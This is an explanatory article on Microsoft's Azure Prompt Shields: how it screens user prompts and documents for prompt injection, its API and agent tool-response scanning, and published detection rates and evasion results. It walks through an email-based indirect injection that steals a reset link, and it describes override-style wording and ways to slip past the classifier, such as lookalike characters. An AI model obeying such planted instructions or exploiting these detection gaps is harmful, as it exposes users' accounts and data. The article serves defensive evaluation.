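# Azure Prompt Shields: how it screens for document attacks and how tests have evaded it

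## What is a document attack, and why use a classifier against it?

Azure Prompt Shields is a Microsoft classifier that checks text before it reaches a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot. It flags text that looks like an attempt to take control of the model. This kind of check is called a guardrail. Microsoft sells Prompt Shields through Azure AI Content Safety, a cloud service that screens the inputs and outputs of AI models, and through Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building AI applications.

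Microsoft's Foundry documentation distinguishes user prompt attacks from document attacks. In a user prompt attack, or jailbreak, the user tries to make the model ignore its rules. In a document attack, a third party plants instructions in a document, email or web page that the model will later read on someone else's behalf. Researchers usually call this "indirect prompt injection", and Microsoft also uses "cross-domain prompt injection attack", or XPIA. Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi (2023) gave an early account of it in *Not what you've signed up for*, when most work assumed that the user was the one prompting the model. They demonstrated it on Bing's GPT-4 chat.

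Direct prompt injection, where the attacker is the user, mostly overlaps with jailbreaking, and Microsoft treats the two as one. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a jailbreak, which defeats the model's safety training, from an injection, which defeats the application's instructions and may not ask for anything the training forbids.

### Eve's email to Bob

*Azure AI announces Prompt Shields for Jailbreak and Indirect prompt injection attacks* (Zarfati, 2024) explains the threat with the example of an email assistant. Bob uses the assistant to summarise long threads, and it can read his mail but not write any. Eve sends him a long email that looks ordinary, except that a few lines near the bottom tell the assistant to find a password-reset message in Bob's mailbox, copy the reset link, and request a page from Eve's website with that link encoded in the address.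 They also tell it not to mention any of this.

When Bob asks for a summary, the application pastes Eve's email after a template written by its developer, which requests a summary of no more than 50 words. The model receives a single piece of text containing instructions, an email, and then more instructions, and nothing in it shows that the last instructions are Eve's. The application can't send mail, but it can fetch web pages. If the model follows Eve's instructions, the request for her page delivers the reset link to her server, and she can take over Bob's account.

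In a document attack, the user is the victim, and the hostile text arrives in material that the user didn't write and may not have read closely. This differs from a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker, enters the hostile text in the prompt box, and usually harms whoever runs the service. Ho, in *Safeguarding AI against 'jailbreaks' and other prompt attacks*, gives the example of someone coaxing a customer service tool into generating offensive content. Microsoft, in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (2025), mentions white text on a white background and non-printing characters as ways to hide the text in a document attack, though a plain text file also works. The damage depends on what the application can access. An assistant that can send messages might send phishing links to the victim's colleagues from the victim's own address, and one that can run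 code might run the attacker's commands with the victim's permissions.

Document attacks also differ from jailbreaks in their wording. Jailbreaks often contain telltale phrases, such as an order to disregard earlier instructions, while a document attack can be a plain request. Zarfati's example is a line asking the assistant to forward recent important emails to some address. This would be a normal request from Bob, but in an email from Eve it is an attempt to steal emails. A detector needs information about where the sentence came from to classify both cases correctly.

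### Why the model cannot reliably tell who is speaking

Jacob and colleagues write the application's input as p‖d, where p is the prompt, including the developer's instructions and the user's request, d is the outside data, and ‖ means that the software joins the two strings end to end. The model handles the result as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next one. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C (2025) argues that the root problem is that predicting the next token involves no inherent distinction between data and instructions.

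David C compares this with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Developers can stop that properly with a "parameterised query", which sends the command and the form's contents separately so that the database engine can never treat the contents as a command. He doubts that LLMs will ever have an equivalent.

Developers label each part of a modern model's input with a role, and the model's makers train it to rank the roles. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) gives OpenAI's order as system messages, the developer, the user, and then the output of tools, which is where a fetched web page or email normally arrives. Each role's instructions, taken in that order, narrow the set of all possible responses, and the model should ignore any instructions that would leave the set empty. Read literally, this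 rule does not obviously protect Bob. The assistant could write a 50-word summary and also do what Eve's email asks, so the two instructions do not conflict. For the rule to block Eve's instruction, someone higher in the ranking must have told the assistant not to follow instructions that arrive by email.

There is also evidence that models do not track the labels well. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained simple probes on the internal activity of four models to estimate which role each model assigns to a token. They then put tool-output tags around text written by real users. The estimated probability of "user" stayed between 76% and 88%, though it should have dropped to about zero if the tags alone determined the role. In a separate test of 1,000 attempts to make an agent give away a file, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where the planted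 command registered least as user text, and 70% of the time where it registered most. The probed models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the largest commercial systems may behave differently.

A model can follow instructions in its data even when no attacker put them there. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated email client that was told only to summarise emails and to ignore requests inside them. One email, about a team-building event, asked the reader to send a confirmation, and the model sent it. The researchers measured the problem by placing harmless, unrelated questions in texts that models had to process. For example, a model might have to judge the mood of a paragraph about a product launch that ended by asking what a group of crows is called. If the output contained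 the word "murder", the model had answered the question instead of treating it as text. Among the questions a model answers when they appear in its instructions, the score is the percentage it leaves unanswered when they appear in the data. GPT-4 scored 20.8% with a plain set-up and 95.3% with a carefully chosen prompt, which still left hundreds of failures in a test set of 9,160 items. The models tested date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

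Training has since made models more robust. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, on conflicts between roles, and its average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against human testers who adapted their attacks, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. The trained model still gave way to these testers in nearly 12% of cases, which is why there is interest in catching hostile text before the model sees it.

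### What a text classifier does

A classifier sorts texts into categories, here "attack" and "no attack". It splits the text into tokens, converts them to numbers, and computes a score, typically between 0 and 1, for how much the text resembles the attacks in its training data. If the score is above a threshold, the classifier labels the text an attack. The application then has to act on that label, usually by blocking the text.

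Microsoft's *Prompt Shields* documentation from 2024 gives two examples for documents. It classifies a short apology to John with a link in it as harmless, and a request to announce on the company blog that the firm's security has been breached as an indirect attack. Neither contains a word that would ordinarily look suspicious, so the classifier has to learn that a command like the second does not belong in a document.

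Two rates measure how well a classifier separates attacks from harmless text. The detection rate, also called recall or true positive rate, is the share of attacks it flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts it flags. Neither means much without the other, since a classifier that flagged everything would have a detection rate of 100%.

Similar names make the published figures easy to mix up. Prompt Shields is Microsoft's product. Prompt Guard is Meta's detector, which anyone can download. PromptShield is an academic detector that Jacob and colleagues built at Berkeley and the King Abdulaziz City for Science and Technology. *PIShield* (2025) describes another academic detector, which reads the internal features of an existing LLM. Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) get both companies' product names wrong in *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*,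 writing "Azure Prompt Shield" for Microsoft's and, in one place, "Meta Prompt Shield" for Meta's.

The table shows how the results changed when Jacob and colleagues ran Meta's Prompt Guard at three thresholds. The last two columns apply the rates they measured to a hypothetical mailbox of 100,000 emails, 100 of which contain an attack.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False positive rate | Attacks missed, of 100 | Harmless emails flagged, of 99,900 |
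|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22.82% | 2.91% | 77 | 2,907 |
| 0.999 | 17.02% | 1.80% | 83 | 1,798 |
| 0.99988 | 12.81% | 1.03% | 87 | 1,029 |

A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and more missed attacks. The last column also shows why a false positive rate that looks small can still be a serious problem. Attacks are so rare that even at the strictest setting, the classifier flags about 80 harmless emails for every attack it catches. Because of this base rate problem, Jacob and colleagues first choose a tolerable false positive rate, then find the threshold that gives it, and then measure how many attacks the detector catches.

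A detection rate also depends heavily on the test set. Meta had reported that the same detector caught 71% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate, but it caught under 13% here. Detection rates measured on different sets of attacks are therefore not comparable, even for the same product.

Nobody outside Microsoft can draw up such a table for Prompt Shields from its verdicts alone, because they don't include the score. Hackett and colleagues call this black-box access, where the attacker learns only the label, or that the system blocked the text. An attacker with white-box access also sees the scores, typically by downloading the model. Suppose changing one word lowers the score from 0.98 to 0.91 and the threshold is 0.5. A white-box attacker can see that the change helped and build on it, but a black-box attacker sees "attack" both times and learns almost nothing.

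### The appeal of a separate classifier, and its weak point

A classifier of this kind can be very small. Hackett and colleagues give 184 million parameters for two open detectors from the security company ProtectAI and 86 million for Meta's Prompt Guard, while LLMs commonly have billions. (Jacob and colleagues list the same Meta model at 279 million, probably because one count leaves out the table that converts tokens to numbers.) A small model that computes one score and writes no text takes little enough time and computing power to run on every incoming document. Jacob and colleagues call such detectors "plug-and-play" because a developer can put one in front of an existing LLM without retraining it. The vendor can also update the detector separately, and Microsoft says it continually updates Prompt Shields for new techniques.

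Smaller classifiers tend to be less accurate. When Jacob and colleagues trained models of several sizes on the same data, the smallest, with 61 million parameters, caught 7.6% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate, and the largest, with 8 billion, caught 94.8%. Accuracy did not always rise with size, however. A model with 223 million parameters caught more attacks than one with 751 million at the same false positive rate.

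Even a larger classifier would have a structural weakness, because one model checks the text and another acts on it. Hackett and colleagues point out that a guardrail and the LLM behind it can have entirely different training data, and that the guardrail may accept shorter inputs or support fewer tokens. The two may therefore interpret the same text differently. For example, if someone replaces a word's letters with lookalikes, the LLM may still understand the word while the classifier receives tokens unlike anything it has learned to flag.

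The mismatch can also produce nuisance false alarms, when the classifier flags a passage that the LLM would have treated as ordinary text. A missed attack is dangerous because the application will usually pass the text on after a "no attack" verdict, even though that verdict is based only on how the text looked to the classifier, not on what the LLM will do with it. Microsoft classes Prompt Shields as a probabilistic defence, which makes an attack less likely to succeed but may miss some, and describes detection with a hard guarantee as an open research problem.

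## How does Prompt Shields screen prompts and documents?

Prompt Shields began in November 2023 as Jailbreak Risk Detection, a preview feature of Azure AI Content Safety that detected only jailbreaks. Zarfati announced the new name and a check for documents on 28 March 2024. Microsoft described the document check as "a new model", so at launch it didn't just apply the old jailbreak detector to documents.

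Prompt Shields left the preview stage and became generally available in August 2024, according to *What's new in Azure AI Content Safety*, the service's changelog, though Microsoft's blog post announcing the release is dated 3 September. Microsoft explained in a second post that the release covered both Azure AI Content Safety and Azure OpenAI Service. Developers can still use Prompt Shields in two ways, by calling its API (programming interface) directly from an application or by switching on the check inside the platform that runs the model. That platform is now Microsoft Foundry, which groups Prompt Shields with its other filters under the name "guardrails".

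Later changes have mostly concerned where the checks run. With Foundry Control Plane, a set of tools for managing AI agents, Microsoft extended guardrails from inputs and outputs to the agents' use of tools. In 2026 it also widened the content safety policies in Azure API Management, a gateway that companies place between their applications and the models. According to InfoQ's *Azure API Management Ships Unified Model API and MCP Content Safety* (2026), those policies now cover messages between agents and tool calls made over MCP, a common standard for connecting models to tools. This change applies to content safety in general and doesn't show that the document classifier reads this traffic. Microsoft's documentation dates the versions of the API but gives no version number for the classifier behind it, although the organisers of LLMail-Inject, Microsoft's public contest in attacking an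 email assistant, distinguished two versions of the classifier.

### One call to the API

Whether a request to forward emails is an attack depends on who wrote it. Developers give Prompt Shields this information by choosing which field of the API request each text goes into. *Azure Prompt Shields*, a page in Mozilla.ai's documentation for its any-guardrail software, describes one field for the user's prompt and another for a list of documents. At least one field must be filled. Before sending anything to the LLM, Bob's email assistant would put his request for a summary in the first field and Eve's email in the second.

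Both fields take plain text, so an application that reads PDFs or web pages has to extract the text first. Extraction usually turns white text on a white background into ordinary text, so the classifier receives Eve's instructions even though Bob can't see them.

The service then returns `attackDetected`, which is either true or false, for the prompt and for each document. If the classifier works as intended, Bob's prompt gets "false" and Eve's email gets "true". The service doesn't return a score, so Mozilla.ai's software, which uses the same score field for other detectors, can only fill in 1.0 or 0.0 for Prompt Shields.

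When an application calls the API directly, Prompt Shields returns a verdict but doesn't block anything, and Microsoft leaves it to the application to block the prompt or take some other defensive action. TrueFoundry, which makes a gateway for AI applications, blocks the whole request if any verdict is true. Since each document has its own verdict, an application could instead drop only the flagged email and summarise the rest of the thread.

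The developer also has to decide what happens when the service doesn't answer. *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails*, the documentation for API7's AISIX gateway, says the gateway blocks the request by default if the check fails or times out. Mozilla.ai's software likewise treats an unreadable reply as an attack. An application that let the text through in these cases would be unprotected whenever the service was down.

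TrueFoundry runs Prompt Shields only on incoming requests, not on the model's responses. If Prompt Shields returns "false" for Eve's email, it won't detect it when the assistant then fetches her web page.

### Detected, filtered and blocked

In Foundry, the developer builds a guardrail from controls. Each control specifies a risk (such as a document attack), where to scan for it, and an action. The action is either "annotate", which reports a detection, or "annotate and block", which also stops the request. Microsoft's sample configuration annotates attacks in user prompts and blocks attacks in documents.

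The response includes two values for each of these risks. `detected` shows whether the classifier flagged the text, and `filtered` shows whether the platform blocked it. In Microsoft's sample response, `detected` is true and `filtered` is false for a jailbreak, which means the classifier flagged the prompt but the platform still sent it to the model. A tester who counted only blocked requests would record this as a miss, even though the classifier correctly flagged the jailbreak.

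Microsoft suggests switching from "block" to "annotate" when false positives cause trouble. This keeps a record of what the classifier flags, but it removes the protection unless the application acts on the annotations.

An application using Foundry normally sends a list of messages rather than separate fields, so the platform has to find the documents before it can scan them. By default, it checks the latest user message. Microsoft tells developers to mark the start and end of each document with a pair of tags so that it gets the document check. It also tells them to escape the document's contents for JSON, the format used to send messages, so that "é" becomes `\u00E9` and a line break becomes `\n`. Without this escaping, the safety system may fail to parse the document.

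Bob's assistant, as Zarfati described it, does none of this and pastes Eve's email straight after the developer's template. If the assistant sends the result as a user message, Prompt Shields presumably checks the email only for user prompt attacks. That check may not flag a request to find an email and open a link, because Bob might well have typed it himself.

Developers can also end up without the document check if they follow only Microsoft's recommendation for production use, which is the stable 2024-02-01 version of Foundry's model API. For detecting document attacks, the same guide recommends 2024-04-01-preview or later, though it warns that preview versions may contain breaking changes. The default settings may not cover documents either. Microsoft lists "user prompt injection attacks" among the risks that its default policies address, but the configuration guide labels detection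 of indirect attacks optional.

Prompt Shields can also alert a company's security staff. Its detections go to Microsoft Defender for Cloud, a security monitoring service, and appear as alerts in the Defender XDR portal, where staff can compare them with other incidents. Microsoft's *Enhance AI security with Azure Prompt Shields and Azure AI Content Safety*, from June 2025, describes an integration that also shows the alerts to developers in Foundry. The alerts help when an attacker makes repeated attempts and the classifier catches some of them, but an attack it misses produces no Prompt Shields alert.

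### Scanning what an agent's tools return

An agent is an LLM application that chooses and carries out its own steps, often by calling tools such as a search engine. It may fetch documents that nobody had seen when the user made the request. If Bob asks an agent to find last month's invoices, the agent may not retrieve Eve's email until it searches his mailbox, so a scan run when Bob makes his request would miss the email.

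Foundry therefore offers four "intervention points", as Microsoft calls them:

- the user's input
- the call that an agent is about to make to a tool
- the tool's response
- the final output

Prompt Shields looks for user prompt attacks in the user's input, the only place they can arrive. It looks for document attacks in the user's input, which may include tagged documents, and in tool responses. Microsoft says that when a control covers tool responses, the service scans everything the tool returns before the agent saves it, and stops the agent immediately if it detects an attack. Agents have no annotate-only option, so a false positive in a tool response ends the task.

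Tool-response scanning is still in preview and works only for agents built in the Foundry Agent Service, and only with tools that support it. Microsoft lists eight supported tools. Bing Grounding, Bing Custom Search and Azure AI Search run searches, and Browser Automation operates a web browser. SharePoint Grounding and Fabric Data Agent draw on a company's own files and data, while OpenAPI and Azure Functions connect the agent to other services or to the developer's own code.

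The control has no effect on what any other tool returns to an agent. The list includes no dedicated email tool, although a developer could connect a mail system through OpenAPI or Azure Functions.

An agent inherits its model's guardrail unless the developer gives it a custom one, which replaces the model's completely. Microsoft illustrates this with its violence filter, but the rule is general. If a developer turns on document scanning for a model and then gives the agent a custom guardrail without it, the agent has no document scanning, even though the model's settings still show it as on.

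Microsoft estimates that scanning adds 50 to 100 milliseconds per intervention point, depending on text length and the number of controls. For an agent that calls ten tools in sequence, scanning the tool responses would add roughly half a second to a second.

### What counts as an attack

Microsoft documents four classes of attack for user prompts. For documents it lists the same four and adds six more.

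| Class | What it covers | User prompts | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing system rules | Telling the model to ignore its rules, or asking for an assistant that has none | Yes | Yes |
| Conversation mock-up | Invented turns of conversation inside a single message | Yes | Yes |
| Role-play | Giving the model a persona without its usual limits, or human feelings and opinions | Yes | Yes |
| Encoding attacks | Using encodings, ciphers or unusual styles of language to get around the rules | Yes | Yes |
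| Manipulated content | Commands to falsify, hide or promote information | No | Yes |
| Access to infrastructure | Commands to create backdoors or gain extra privileges | No | Yes |
| Information gathering | Commands to access, change, delete or steal data | No | Yes |
| Availability | Commands that make the model unusable, block a capability or force wrong answers | No | Yes |
| Fraud | Commands to obtain money or passwords, or to act for the user without permission | No | Yes |
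| Malware | Commands to spread malware through links, emails and the like | No | Yes |

The four shared classes cover ways an attacker manipulates the model, which often leave traces in the wording, while the six document classes concern what a command would do if the model obeyed it.

In Microsoft's example of an encoding attack, a user wants to talk only in URL encoding, which turns a space in a web address into `%20`. The description also mentions "a character transformation method", which could cover many techniques. Microsoft doesn't list the transformations it trained the classifier on, so the description doesn't show how many variants the classifier can catch.

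The email-forwarding example shows why the document classes are harder to detect. Zarfati gives the request in two forms. In the first, a fake system-message marker and an order to ignore earlier instructions come before the request, and that wording is suspicious wherever it appears. In the second, only a polite greeting comes before it. The same words are then harmless if they come from Bob but hostile if they come from Eve, so the classifier has to rely on the field or the tags to tell the two cases apart.

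Ordinary documents are full of instructions, so knowing that a text is a document isn't enough to identify an attack either. A manager may email Bob asking him to forward the minutes to a client, or the IT department may send a memo telling staff to delete old files. Both instructions are harmless because they are meant for a human reader, but that often isn't explicit in the text. Zarfati describes the target as any "out of place" command, and whether a command is out of place depends on the document and on what the user asked for. An application can send Bob's request along with the email, but Microsoft's documentation doesn't explain whether Prompt Shields considers his request when it judges the email.

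### Limits on length and language

A preview-period version of Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* lists a limit of 10,000 characters for the prompt and up to five documents totaling 10,000 characters, or about 1,600 words in English. Documentation from TrueFoundry and API7 still gives the 10,000-character figure in 2026. The five-document limit may have changed since the preview.

Text longer than 10,000 characters causes an error. Microsoft lists excessive length as one cause of the API's "400 Bad Request" response, and TrueFoundry warns that longer prompts fail unless the application splits them. An error is safer than silently ignoring everything after the first 10,000 characters, since Eve's instructions come near the end of a long email. But the application still has to handle the unchecked text.

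According to *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails*, the AISIX gateway splits long text into chunks of up to 10,000 characters and sends each in its own call, one after another, with no cap on the number of chunks and no overall deadline. A report of 200,000 characters, or about 100 pages, would need 20 calls.

Splitting also raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless chunks and its errors are independent. It would then have about an 18% chance of flagging at least one of the 20 chunks (1 − 0.99²⁰). The real figure would probably be lower, because chunks of the same report resemble one another and tend to be classified the same way, but it would still be above 1%. A split can also cut an instruction in half or separate it from the text that makes it look suspicious.

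These figures apply to the standalone API. Microsoft's guide to configuring guardrails gives no length limit for the built-in check in Foundry and doesn't explain how the check handles a very long tagged document. A developer who relies on the check could find out by placing a known test attack at the end of such a document.

Microsoft supported only English in the preview but has since trained and tested the models on eight languages: Chinese, English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Portuguese and Spanish. Microsoft says the service detects the language automatically. It also accepts text in many other languages, but Microsoft warns that the quality may vary and tells customers to do their own testing. In a document attack, the attacker chooses the language, and an LLM may follow instructions in one that Microsoft never tested the classifier on.

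### What Microsoft has published about the model

Ho calls Prompt Shields "a fine-tuned model", which means Microsoft took an existing model and trained it further for this task. Microsoft trained it on known prompt injection techniques in multiple languages and says it regularly adds defences against new types of attack as they emerge. A new technique may therefore work until Microsoft learns of it and updates the model, unless it resembles one in the training data.

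Mozilla.ai names spotlighting as the published basis for the document detector, but Microsoft describes spotlighting as a way to prevent attacks and Prompt Shields as a way to detect them. Spotlighting is an optional setting in Foundry and is off by default.

Microsoft has not published the model's architecture, its training data or the threshold at which a text counts as an attack. The 2024 announcement implied that the prompt check and the document check used separate models, but it is unclear whether they still do.

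Developers can't adjust the threshold at which Prompt Shields flags an attack. Foundry lets them set the severity at which it filters hateful, sexual, violent or self-harm content, but for prompt and document attacks they can decide where to scan and whether to block, not how sensitive the classifier is. A bank that wants to catch more attacks therefore gets the same yes or no for a given text as a newsroom that wants fewer false alarms. That verdict may also change over time, because Microsoft can update the classifier without changing the API, and developers have no version number to check when results differ.

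## What accuracy has Microsoft claimed, and how does it do on undisguised attacks?

Microsoft does not appear to have published a detection rate or a false positive rate for Prompt Shields. When Zarfati announced the document check in March 2024, he wrote that the service could "effectively identify" threats in user prompts and third-party data, and Microsoft used the same phrase in its post on general availability that September. Neither post contains a figure or describes a test.

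Meta was more specific about its own detector that year, which gave outsiders figures to check. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) reports that Prompt Guard caught 97.5% of jailbreaks with a false positive rate of 3.9%, on prompts Meta had kept out of the training data. It also reports the 71% figure for indirect injections, which fell sharply on the test set of Jacob and colleagues.

The September post also makes it unclear what counts as a correct verdict. In one of Microsoft's examples, a platform for writing marketing copy uses Prompt Shields to block prompts that ask for defamatory content or hate speech. But a plain request for hate speech doesn't fit any of the four classes of user prompt attack that Microsoft documents, and Azure has a separate filter for hateful content. A tester who relied on this example would record misses on texts that the classifier isn't meant to flag.

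In June 2025 Microsoft also claimed that Prompt Shields has "contextual awareness", which leads to fewer false positives because the service can distinguish attacks from genuine user prompts. Microsoft didn't say whether it was comparing the service with an earlier version, a competitor or something else, and it named no test set. Its explanation mentions only user prompts, so it is unclear whether the claim extends to harmless documents.

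A month later, Microsoft's security team was more guarded, describing Prompt Shields as a "probabilistic" defence that may miss attacks. It said Microsoft designs its own systems on the assumption that some injections will get through. It attributed the uncertainty of such defences to randomness, such as in how an LLM picks its next word. That explanation doesn't fit a classifier well, because a classifier normally gives the same text the same verdict every time. An attacker who finds an email that it misses can therefore expect it to miss that email again, at least until Microsoft updates the model.

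### Two scores from a paper about another detector

The closest thing to an official accuracy figure comes from research on TaskTracker, a detector that Microsoft developed separately. TaskTracker records an LLM's internal activity after it reads the user's task and again after it reads the outside text, then checks the difference for signs that the LLM has taken on a new task. *Get my drift?* (2024) compared TaskTracker with Prompt Shields and Prompt Guard on two datasets.

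| Detector | The paper's own test set | Non-public set of about 13,000 texts |
|---|---|---|
| TaskTracker | 0.996 | 0.934 (0.989 after retraining) |
| Prompt Shields | 0.988 | 0.959 |
| Prompt Guard | 0.974 | 0.728 |

The scores are ROC AUCs, the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. An AUC of 0.959 means that the classifier scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless text 95.9% of the time, compared with 50% (an AUC of 0.5) for random guessing.

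A classifier can have a high AUC and still catch only a modest share of attacks at the threshold a customer gets. If the scores for attacks and for harmless texts formed two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.988 would correspond to catching about 81% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate, and 0.959 to about 55%. Real scores may not follow bell curves, so these figures are illustrations, not estimates for Prompt Shields. The paper calls Prompt Shields a black-box classifier, so the researchers may have had only its verdicts to work with. In that case, the AUC is the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless texts that passed, and 0.959 would imply a detection rate of at least 91.8%.

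The second set is more relevant to document attacks because it includes long documents, synthetic emails, text in several languages, code, and very subtly worded injections. Some documents exceed 10,000 tokens, which is far longer than the 10,000 characters the public API accepts per call, so the researchers must have split them or reached the classifier some other way.

Microsoft had also trained Prompt Shields on data with a similar distribution to the test data. Prompt Guard, which hadn't been trained on similar data, dropped from 0.974 to 0.728. *Get my drift?* doesn't test Prompt Shields on data that unfamiliar, and its score could drop a lot there. *When Benchmarks Lie*, which studied classifiers on 18 datasets, found that testing on the same sources as the training data inflated AUC by 8.4 percentage points overall. For individual datasets, the gap in accuracy ranged from 1% to 25%.

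### The Mindgard and Lancaster baseline

The best-known figures from outside Microsoft come from Hackett and colleagues at the security company Mindgard and Lancaster University. Mindgard sells automated attack testing for AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in showing that guardrails fail. The study covered six guardrails: Prompt Shields, two detectors from ProtectAI, Meta's Prompt Guard, Nvidia's NeMo Guard Jailbreak Detect, and a prompt injection detector from Vijil.

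According to Mindgard, the researchers placed each guardrail in front of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, so that a prompt had to pass the guardrail to reach the model. They used 78 jailbreaks and a public collection called safe-guard-prompt-injection. They had white-box access to the other five guardrails but only black-box access to Prompt Shields.

The study mainly tests altered prompts, but the researchers first ran them unaltered. Prompt Shields caught 70 of the 78 jailbreaks (89.74%). With so few prompts, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 81% to 95%. Mindgard had measured a similar baseline for jailbreaks in 2024, 89.03%, with Prompt Shields in front of ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo (*Bypassing Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails*). No whole number out of 78 gives that percentage, so the earlier test must have used different prompts or a different way of counting. Two results near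 90% make it less likely that the later one was a fluke, though the two sets may share prompts.

Prompt Shields caught 58.92% of injections, but it isn't clear which prompts this figure covers. The researchers used 476 injections from the public collection in their evasion tests, but no whole number out of 476 gives 58.92% (280 gives 58.82% and 281 gives 59.03%). The figure does match 383 out of 650. The baseline therefore seems to come from a larger set than the evasion tests, so the difference between their results wouldn't show how much an alteration helped.

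### Which check did the injections go through?

Prompt Shields has one check for user prompts and another for documents, because a request that is harmless in a user prompt can be an attack in a document. Zarfati's example was a line asking an assistant to forward important emails. If a tester sends that line as a user prompt and Prompt Shields returns "no attack", the classifier has worked as Microsoft designed it to, but a benchmark that labels the line an injection would record a miss.

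Mindgard appears to have tested the user prompt check, because it describes prompts passing through a guardrail on their way to GPT-4o-mini and doesn't mention documents. In an ordinary Azure deployment, text that arrives that way without document tags gets only the user prompt check. This is clearer for the 2024 test, because Mindgard dates its discovery to 20 February and its first analysis to 1 March, before Microsoft had released a document check.

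The 58.92% is therefore best read as the detection rate for injections typed into the prompt box, not as the share of hostile emails or web pages that Prompt Shields catches. The document check might do better, because it covers six more classes of attack, or worse, because a long document gives an attacker more ordinary text to hide a command in. Sending the same 650 texts through both fields of the API would at least show how many of the 267 misses were due to using the prompt field.

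There is also no false positive rate to set beside these results, because both sets of prompts that Mindgard describes consist entirely of attacks.

### Tests that included harmless prompts

*Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* (Palit and Woods, 2025) did include harmless prompts. The two University of Edinburgh researchers found 13 security tools for LLMs but could evaluate only seven, because most owners of proprietary tools didn't take part. They accessed Prompt Shields through an ordinary Azure resource.

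Their benchmark has 500 prompts, 379 of them attacks. It simulates four applications: a French translator, a finance chatbot with access to bank details, a tool that turns questions into database queries, and a general chatbot. The researchers wrote some attacks by hand and generated others with software. They then ran the tools twice, once on the prompts alone and once with the application's own instructions in front of each prompt.

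With those instructions included, Prompt Shields had an accuracy of 58.8%, a precision of 0.952 and an F1 score of 0.638. Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are attacks. F1 combines precision P with the detection rate R in the formula F1 = 2PR / (P + R). Solving this for R gives

R = (F1 × P) / (2P − F1) = (0.638 × 0.952) / (1.904 − 0.638) ≈ 0.48.

The figures are consistent with Prompt Shields catching 182 of 379 attacks and flagging 9 of 121 harmless prompts, a false positive rate of about 7%.

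Accuracy is misleading on this set because 75.8% of the prompts are attacks. A tool that flagged every prompt would be 75.8% accurate, well above Prompt Shields and slightly above the best security tool, Lakera Guard, at 74.6%. Palit and Woods also asked ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo to act as a detector. It flagged 98.9% of attacks and 85.9% of harmless prompts, yet its accuracy was 78.4%.

The 48% figure also covers disguised attacks, since many of the prompts split the hostile text into pieces, misspell it or encode it, which should make them harder to detect. The 7% probably overstates false alarms in ordinary use, because the researchers built 30 of the harmless prompts with the same techniques as the attacks.

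Palit and Woods ran a second test on a public collection from the company Deepset, with 263 attacks and 399 harmless prompts. Prompt Shields had a precision of 1.0, meaning no false alarms, but it caught only 38.9% of the attacks. Its competitor Lakera Guard caught 70.7% and flagged only 0.7% of the harmless prompts, so it is hard to attribute Prompt Shields' misses to the prompts being impossible to classify.

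### What rival vendors report

Other figures come from companies that sell competing products. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a benchmark of 33 guardrails and general-purpose models, argues that existing comparisons are often biased towards vendors. It mentions an index whose publisher's own products top most categories.

The same pattern appears in GuardionAI's *Comprehensive benchmark for prompt injection detection across languages*, which ranks the vendor's own ModernGuard first and Prompt Shields second. Prompt Shields caught 27.9% of attacks and flagged 2.4% of harmless texts, while ModernGuard caught 84.6% and flagged 16.3%. The ranking uses F1. ModernGuard's much higher detection rate raises its score, and its nearly seven times as many false alarms lower it only slightly because attacks are so common in the test data. Comparing the two at the same false positive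 rate would be fairer.

NeuralTrust, another vendor, says it did compare at matched rates, and that its own model beat Prompt Shields by 59 percentage points on jailbreak detection. Since no detector can catch more than 100%, Prompt Shields would have caught at most 41% of the jailbreaks, whereas Mindgard measured about 90%. The two tests probably used very different jailbreaks, and a vendor has an incentive to include the kinds its own model handles well. Updates to Prompt Shields between the tests may also explain some of the difference.

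| Test of Prompt Shields | Attacks | Caught | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mindgard, 2024 | Jailbreaks | 89.03% | No figure |
| Hackett and colleagues | 78 jailbreaks | 89.74% | No figure |
| Hackett and colleagues | Injections, apparently 650 | 58.92% | No figure |
| Palit and Woods, own benchmark | 379 mixed, many disguised | 48% | 7% |
| Palit and Woods, Deepset prompts | 263 injections | 38.9% | 0% |
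| GuardionAI (vendor) | Injections in several languages | 27.9% | 2.4% |

On every test set other than the two made up only of jailbreaks, Prompt Shields missed more than 40% of the attacks. It also flagged relatively few harmless prompts, which suggests that Microsoft set the threshold high to avoid false alarms. The exact percentages aren't comparable, and the classifier has changed since the earlier tests. None of these tests measured how often the document check catches an ordinary, undisguised document attack. The largest body of evidence on emails comes from the LLMail-Inject contest, where people wrote emails specifically to get past the defences.

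### How many alerts would be real?

Suppose a company scans 100,000 documents, 10 of which contain an attack, with a classifier that catches 60% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless documents. The 60% is roughly Mindgard's figure for injections, and the 1% is an assumption.

The classifier catches 6 of the 10 attacks. It also flags 1% of the other 99,990 documents, or about 1,000. The company therefore gets about 1,006 alerts, of which about one in 168 is real. Blocking every flagged document may be acceptable when a false alarm only means that an employee has to read an email without a summary, but staff who investigate each alert will soon stop expecting to find an attack.

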